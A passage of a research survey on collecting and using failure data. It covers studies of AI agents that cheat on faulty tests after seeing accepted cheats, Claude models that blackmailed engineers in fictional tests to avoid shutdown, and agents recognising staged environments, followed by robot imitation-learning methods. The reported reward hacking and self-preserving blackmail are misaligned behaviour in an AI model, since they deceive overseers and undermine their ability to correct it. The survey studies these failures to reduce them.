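Recorded misconduct can also influence an agent without training, if the agent reads the record while it works. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report any task it could not complete.

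In teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the file still cheated, perhaps partly because the rejected code showed them a method that worked. Even after seeing six teammates fail the faulty test honestly, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the file was empty.

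Agents could also carry the habit over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%).

These agents' weights never changed, so the experiments concern how agents use records they can read. Vaid describes the effect of an accepted cheat in a training set as an open problem. But the result applies directly to teams that give their agents a searchable archive of past runs. These teams should probably remove cheating runs from the archive and keep them elsewhere for investigators. Vaid suggests testing whether removal stops the spread.

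### Teaching good conduct instead

If copying misconduct is dangerous, a developer can use the record to identify a weakness and then train on something else. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on three such tests:

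| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude behaves well and explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had a small effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour made the examples far more effective. The advice data had about 1/28 as much text as the largest set but worked as well, although in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it.

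The model that trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on cases similar to those in the test improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct on the separate audit measures. That can leave a developer worse off, because the problem remains but the test no longer detects it. The same could happen to a company that trains its agent on close copies of its own past incidents.

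The quality of the explanations mattered too. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added data.

Documents can support this kind of training. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before teaching them through examples, and report much less misconduct in tests of this type. Jose and Stastny's documents had the opposite effect, perhaps because they were written to make reward hacking look good to a model that already associated it with bad behaviour.

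All of this evidence concerns conduct, mostly whether a model takes a harmful action in a fictional dilemma. It does not show that explanations would make an agent better at repairing software. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. To prevent that, a developer has to repair the tests or catch the cheating before it earns a reward.

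## Producing failures on purpose

Some useful failures, such as leaving a mug askew, do not occur in ordinary data collection because skilled operators don't make them. Researchers can get examples by letting the learner make its own mistakes, disturbing the demonstrator, or staging an accident. They can also wait for a trained policy to fail and then record a person correcting the failure.

### Letting the learner make the mistakes

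DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects data from the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. An expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. The policy attempts the task itself.
3. For each situation the policy reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these situations and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
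5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

If the policy leaves the mug askew in step 2, the expert's answer in step 3 shows how to straighten it. The expert can also control the system part of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy acting alone would mostly encounter situations that a better one never reaches.

The guarantee for plain imitation has a term that grows with T², the square of the task's length, because small errors can compound. The equivalent for a policy trained with DAgger is roughly:

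policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTe

Here e is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, rather than those the expert reaches. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it.

If the expert can repair any mistake within five steps, u is about 5 however long the task is. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is then at most 1, compared with 40 under the T² bound. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping an egg, u can be as large as T, and the T² term returns. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being repairable. The policy must also be able to learn the right action in all these extra situations, and in theory the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT.

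Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person provided the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. After 15 rounds, the policy never fell off. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained few corrections.

In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy that imitated it often got stuck right next to an obstacle, where the expert had never been. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck because earlier versions had got stuck in the same way.

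Mistakes that are harmless in a game can cause damage when a real robot makes them. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) also points out that people find it tedious to correct movements that aren't their own. In the paper's simulation of a walking humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the expert.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

DART keeps the expert in control but adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands. If a disturbance pushes the gripper to the left, the expert steers it back, and the recording includes the correction. The policy learns the command the expert intended, not the disturbed one.

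The disturbances should resemble the trained policy's errors, which nobody knows until the policy exists. Laskey and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They train a policy on the data so far, compare its actions with the expert's, and set the noise to match:

noise covariance = average of d·dᵀ, where d = policy's action − expert's action

The covariance describes how large the disturbances are in each direction and how those in different directions vary together. If the policy's errors are mostly sideways, the noise is mostly sideways too. The researchers then scale the covariance to match their guess of the final policy's total error.

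On the humanoid, this noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, and DART's policies did about as well as DAgger's across the walking tasks. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. The supporting theory assumes that the noise doesn't change what the expert does, which may not hold when a person has to work against a controller that twitches.

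The noise may not need careful shaping. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that noise of a fixed size in every direction can prevent errors from growing exponentially, if the expert can recover from small disturbances. The expert doesn't need to answer questions about the learner's mistakes. In the paper's humanoid simulation, this noise was more reliable than both DAgger, which can suffer from poor early policies, and DART, whose noise can become too narrowly shaped.

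Small disturbances produce small corrections, though, and are unlikely to make an operator pick up the wrong object or lift an empty gripper. To record larger mistakes, the operator can fail deliberately, as in *Visual Backtracking Teleoperation* (Brandfonbrener, Tu and colleagues, 2022). The task was to lift a T-shirt off a table. In each recording, the operator closed the gripper just beside the shirt and began to lift, then opened it, went back, and grasped and lifted the shirt.

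Putting all three stages in one recording keeps the lighting, the background and the folds of the shirt similar. If the failures came from separate recordings, a model might learn to treat an irrelevant detail, such as a pen on the table, as a sign of failure. Selvaraj and colleagues found a similar problem with episode length in ArmnetBench.

The researchers trained policies by imitation and by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without new attempts. The offline method they found most successful, IQL, gives each recorded action this weight, apart from a scaling constant:

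weight = exp(Q − V)

Q estimates the future reward after the action, and V estimates the future reward from that situation in general. Closing the gripper on nothing should have a low Q and get little weight, while reopening it should get more. But a model trained only on successes gave high values to a closed, rising gripper whether or not it held the shirt.

Each dataset contained one hour of robot data:

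| Data | Imitation | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 66% | 69% |
| Failure, recovery and success in each recording | 73% | 79% |
| Half successes, half separate failures and recoveries | Not tested | 64% |
| Half successes, half play with various objects | Not tested | 58% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the gain from imitation alone could be due to chance, but the 10-point gain with IQL probably isn't. Every dataset took the same robot time, so the operator had to give up some successes to collect failures. This makes the result better evidence for collecting failures than most of the robot experiments described earlier, which added failures to an unchanged set of successes.

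The third row shows that the gain depends on how the operator records the failures. The values learned from separate failures fitted the training recordings but did not carry over to new ones. However, the experiment covers only one shirt and one main kind of mistake. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also note that the operator has to know in advance how the task tends to go wrong.

### Staging accidents

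Researchers can also cause failures by interfering with the robot or its surroundings. In *COFFAIL*, Mitrevski and Salunke (2026) recorded a two-armed robot performing seven coffee-making skills, such as picking up a cup and stirring. The dataset has 79 successful episodes and 48 anomalous ones, which include missing objects, temporarily blocked cameras and collisions. Written notes mark where each anomaly starts and ends.

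Most of the episodes came from hand-coded scripts, which make the robot's behaviour predictable. For safety, the robot poured small noodles instead of liquid. Noodles can miss the cup, but they don't splash or run under the robot, so these recordings can't show a spreading spill.

Having to clean up after failures also affects which ones people are willing to record. *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023), a robot benchmark, reports that failed pouring attempts needed more cleanup. The researchers therefore collected nearly all the pouring data by teleoperation, in which most attempts succeeded, instead of letting trained policies pour.

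Inexperienced operators make mistakes without having to act them out. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) uses recordings from both novices and experts, including irreversible failures and near misses. However, novices may go wrong in different ways from a neural network.

In simulation, a robot can fail without mess or danger. A program can change one thing in a successful attempt, for example by opening the gripper early, as Kim and colleagues did in the kitchen experiments described earlier. Because the program makes the change, it can record exactly what went wrong and when, so labeling the failure takes no extra work. AHA, a 2024 model for detecting and explaining robot failures, learned from failures of this kind. According to Zheng and colleagues, its developers specified the categories of failure by hand, including incomplete grasps,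 slips and movements to the wrong position.

### Faults and traps for software agents

Software failures are easier to stage because the harness already sits between the model and its tools. The developer can make the harness return an error, an outdated record or nothing.

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice. The harness records the payment in a test account but returns a timeout error to the agent. A careful agent checks the account before trying again, while a careless one pays twice. The developer can run the same task with and without the timeout and compare the results to see how often the fault causes a second payment.

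A developer can also replace the whole tool with an imitation. This can be an ordinary program that imitates a bank's software, for example, or a language model that reads the agent's command and writes a plausible reply. The language model is quicker to set up for an unusual tool, but it may contradict itself. If it reports a balance of $500 and later $5,000 with no deposit in between, its error, rather than the agent's, may have caused a wrong payment. The developer could check such a failure by rerunning the task on a conventional test system that tracks balances correctly.

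Researchers can plant hazards, such as Vaid's faulty programming tests and Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, to see what an agent does when a forbidden option is available. These tests produce examples of misconduct that might take a very long time to appear in ordinary work.

Agents can sometimes recognise a staged environment, as Trajectory Labs' agents did with the copy of Epoch AI's website. Mistaking a real system for a staged one, as Claude Mythos 5 did, is worse. An agent that encounters danger mostly in artificial tests could plausibly learn to treat real danger as another test, so the realism of tests matters for safety as well as for accurate measurement.

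A developer can restart an agent from a stored failure, as Anthropic did in its replays of the Mythos 5 run, instead of inventing a scenario. An agent really reached the starting situation, and only the continuation is new.

### Correcting natural failures

Robot researchers can do the same in simulation. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) restored simulated robots to states in which policies had failed, and people then completed the tasks by remote control. The operators were not given the original successful sequence of actions, so they had to work out how to recover from what they could see.

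On a real robot, a person can take over as the failure happens. In the *RaC* (2025) protocol, the operator first brings the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the step. Software colours the areas of the camera image where the gripper usually was during the original demonstrations. If the policy fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, the operator moves the gripper back to the coloured area for that step and tries again. The robot therefore learns to return to situations it can already handle.

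*FailPoint-X*, from November 2026, provides the most detailed account of what this kind of collection involves. The researchers ran one version of π0.5 on ten groups of simulated tasks at five levels of difficulty. They selected its failures in several stages:

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Attempts generated | 11,190 |
| Failures, after removal of successes and faulty simulations | 2,017 |
| After removal of near-successes and invalid starts | 1,805 |
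| Sent to the annotator | 1,287 |
| Annotated | 753 |
| Released | 629 |

Of the 629 failures, 245 were for training and 384 for testing. The annotator marked a short interval in which each failure began. For each training failure, software picked ten random moments from that interval, and an operator took over from each one. The operator retried until a recovery succeeded, which gave 2,400 accepted recoveries from 2,823 attempts. The log includes every unsuccessful attempt.

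The researchers describe the 629 failures as a "screened, quota-based subset". They aimed for five training failures and eight test failures for each task at each level. One task was to put a yellow book and a red mug on a shelf. At the easiest level, the policy needed 918 attempts to produce 13 training failures. At the fourth level, which used different objects, 30 attempts produced 24. Each level contributed five training failures to the dataset, so the dataset doesn't show how much harder the fourth level was. Using quotas is sensible for comparing training methods, but it means a collection made entirely of failures can also have selection bias.

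The screening also removed 166 failures in which the robot met every requirement except placing the object within 3 cm of the centre. The researchers call these near misses, though the robot nearly succeeded rather than nearly causing an accident. Some may have been worth keeping if, as Miyamoto and colleagues' results suggest, failures that resemble successes are the most useful for training.

Recoveries also have a selection effect, because they exist only for failures that somebody can repair. In one group of tasks, which involved putting an object on a wine rack and closing a drawer, the policy failed all 60 attempts at the fourth level. The operator tried twice from one starting point and ran out of time on both, and collection stopped. The dataset therefore has no recoveries for a task that the policy never completed.

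The researchers compared ways of training the policy on this data. The table gives success within 1,200 steps. The recovery tests cover the three easier levels, and the tests from a normal start cover all five:

| Further training | From a held-out failure | From a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |
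| Recoveries and failed attempts, with learned values | 53.5% | 19.7% |

Training on recoveries more than doubled the policy's ability to recover but made it much worse at the ordinary task. This was partly because the operator's device produced slower movements than the controllers used for the original demonstrations, and the policy copied the slower pace. Adding demonstrations to the training data helped, but under a stricter time limit the policy trained on both still succeeded in only 2.7% of normal starts, compared with 33.6% for the original policy.

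Adding the failed attempts changed recovery by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1). In this experiment, the benefit came from the corrections, not the failures that preceded them. The study did not test whether spending the same human time on new demonstrations would have helped as much.

### Do manufactured failures resemble natural ones?

Zheng and colleagues argue for using a policy's own failures. They say that writing a list of failure types requires expertise, and that such a list can't capture the variety of real mistakes, including small errors that build on one another. The theory behind DAgger also supports using data from situations the policy itself reaches.

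The released failures in *FailPoint-X* show how much a short list could miss:

| Type of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong placement | 195 | 31% |
| Wrong object | 190 | 30% |
| Collision | 94 | 15% |
| Missed grasp | 62 | 10% |
| Stuck | 37 | 6% |
| Dropped object | 37 | 6% |
| Drawer not closed | 14 | 2% |

A generator that produced only missed grasps and drops would cover 16% of these cases. The mixture of failures also changes with difficulty, with missed grasps rising from about 2% of the released failures at the three easier levels to 23% at the two harder ones, which introduce unfamiliar objects. Because of the quotas, these shares are not natural frequencies, but a mixture that was right for familiar objects would still probably be wrong for new ones.

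None of this proves that natural failures train a better policy. Zheng and colleagues' main experiments use the policy's own failures without a comparison group trained on handwritten ones, and *FailPoint-X* does not test whether a policy's own failures are more useful to it than another policy's. The dataset in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* has both kinds, but only 207 trajectories come from π0.5, compared with 4,995 from teleoperation.

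The noise experiments come closer to a direct comparison. DAgger uses the learner's real mistakes, while DART and plain noise use artificial ones, and the artificial ones did as well or better on simulated walking robots. For small movement errors, a disturbance may not need to resemble the policy's own mistake, as long as the expert demonstrates a correction nearby. Extending this to choosing the wrong object would be risky, because no small push on the controls produces that error.

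Natural failures also go out of date. Once a policy has learned to stop dropping the mug, its old drops are no longer typical of its mistakes, which is one reason DAgger collects new data in every round. A failure designed by hand can stay useful for longer if it represents a lasting hazard, such as someone blocking the camera. The obstructions in *COFFAIL* could easily occur in a kitchen, even if they never occur in a policy's test runs in a tidy laboratory.

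A practical way to test whether manufactured failures are realistic is to train a model on them and measure its performance on natural failures that were not used in training. The held-out states in *FailPoint-X* make this test possible for simulated robots. If a team tests only on failures from its own generator, the model could score well just because it has learned how the generator works.

### Cost, danger and rare events

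Producing failures on purpose takes a lot of human time even when nothing breaks. The *FailPoint-X* collection took 14.0 hours of active control and 5.4 hours of annotation, or about 29 seconds for each accepted recovery. That excludes other collection time, such as breaks and setup, and the simulator reset itself, so no one had to do it by hand.

With real robots, somebody usually has to put the objects back between attempts. *Learning Where it Matters* (2026) reports that difficult tasks lead to more failed teleoperation attempts, which put significant strain on the operator. In its experiments, a robot that collected data on its own around the hardest part of a task produced three to five times as many episodes in the same time, mainly because nobody had to reset the scene.

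Severe failures are harder to produce because they are rare. If an accident happens once in 100,000 attempts, a team needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 30 seconds each, those attempts would take one robot 2,500 hours, or more than three months of continuous work. The team would also learn very little from a single example about the different ways the accident can happen.

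Researchers can stage accidents instead of waiting for them to happen, but they can't ethically let a robot arm strike a person to collect data. A padded dummy can replace the person, but it doesn't flinch or reach out at the wrong moment, and those reactions may contribute to injuries. Similarly, a test company for software agents can have invented employees and a fake payroll system, but it won't include all the people and connected systems that determine how far a real mistake spreads.

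Simulation can make rare events more common by starting close to them. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 brings a simulated hand near the gripper, and one in 100 of those ends in an injury. A team would need about a million ordinary attempts to see ten injuries. It could instead run 10,000 attempts, save the roughly ten states with a hand near the gripper, and restart each one 100 times with different random choices. That would produce about ten injuries from 11,000 runs. The injuries would be less varied, since they would all come from about ten starting points.

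The team also needs to record how it reached those states if it wants to estimate risk. An injury rate of 1% after the restarts corresponds to one in 100,000 ordinary attempts. Without that record, the robot would look a thousand times more dangerous than it is. An injury rate from a scenario written by hand can't be converted this way, because nobody knows how often the situation arises.

The method also depends on recognising the warning sign. If a team doesn't think of a hand near the gripper as a warning sign, it won't save states that include one, and a simulator without people will never produce them. The most serious accidents often combine several unlikely events, so they are hard to foresee and take a long time to appear by chance.

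Corrections are of limited use for irreversible failures. An operator can pick up a mug that a robot has dropped, but no later action undoes an injury or recovers a secret that an agent has published. The useful examples show the robot stopping as a hand approaches, or the agent asking before it publishes. To create them, somebody has to decide how early the agent should have stopped. If they choose too early a point, the agent learns to abandon safe work. A collection made only of disasters contains no examples of harmless situations in which the agent should have continued.
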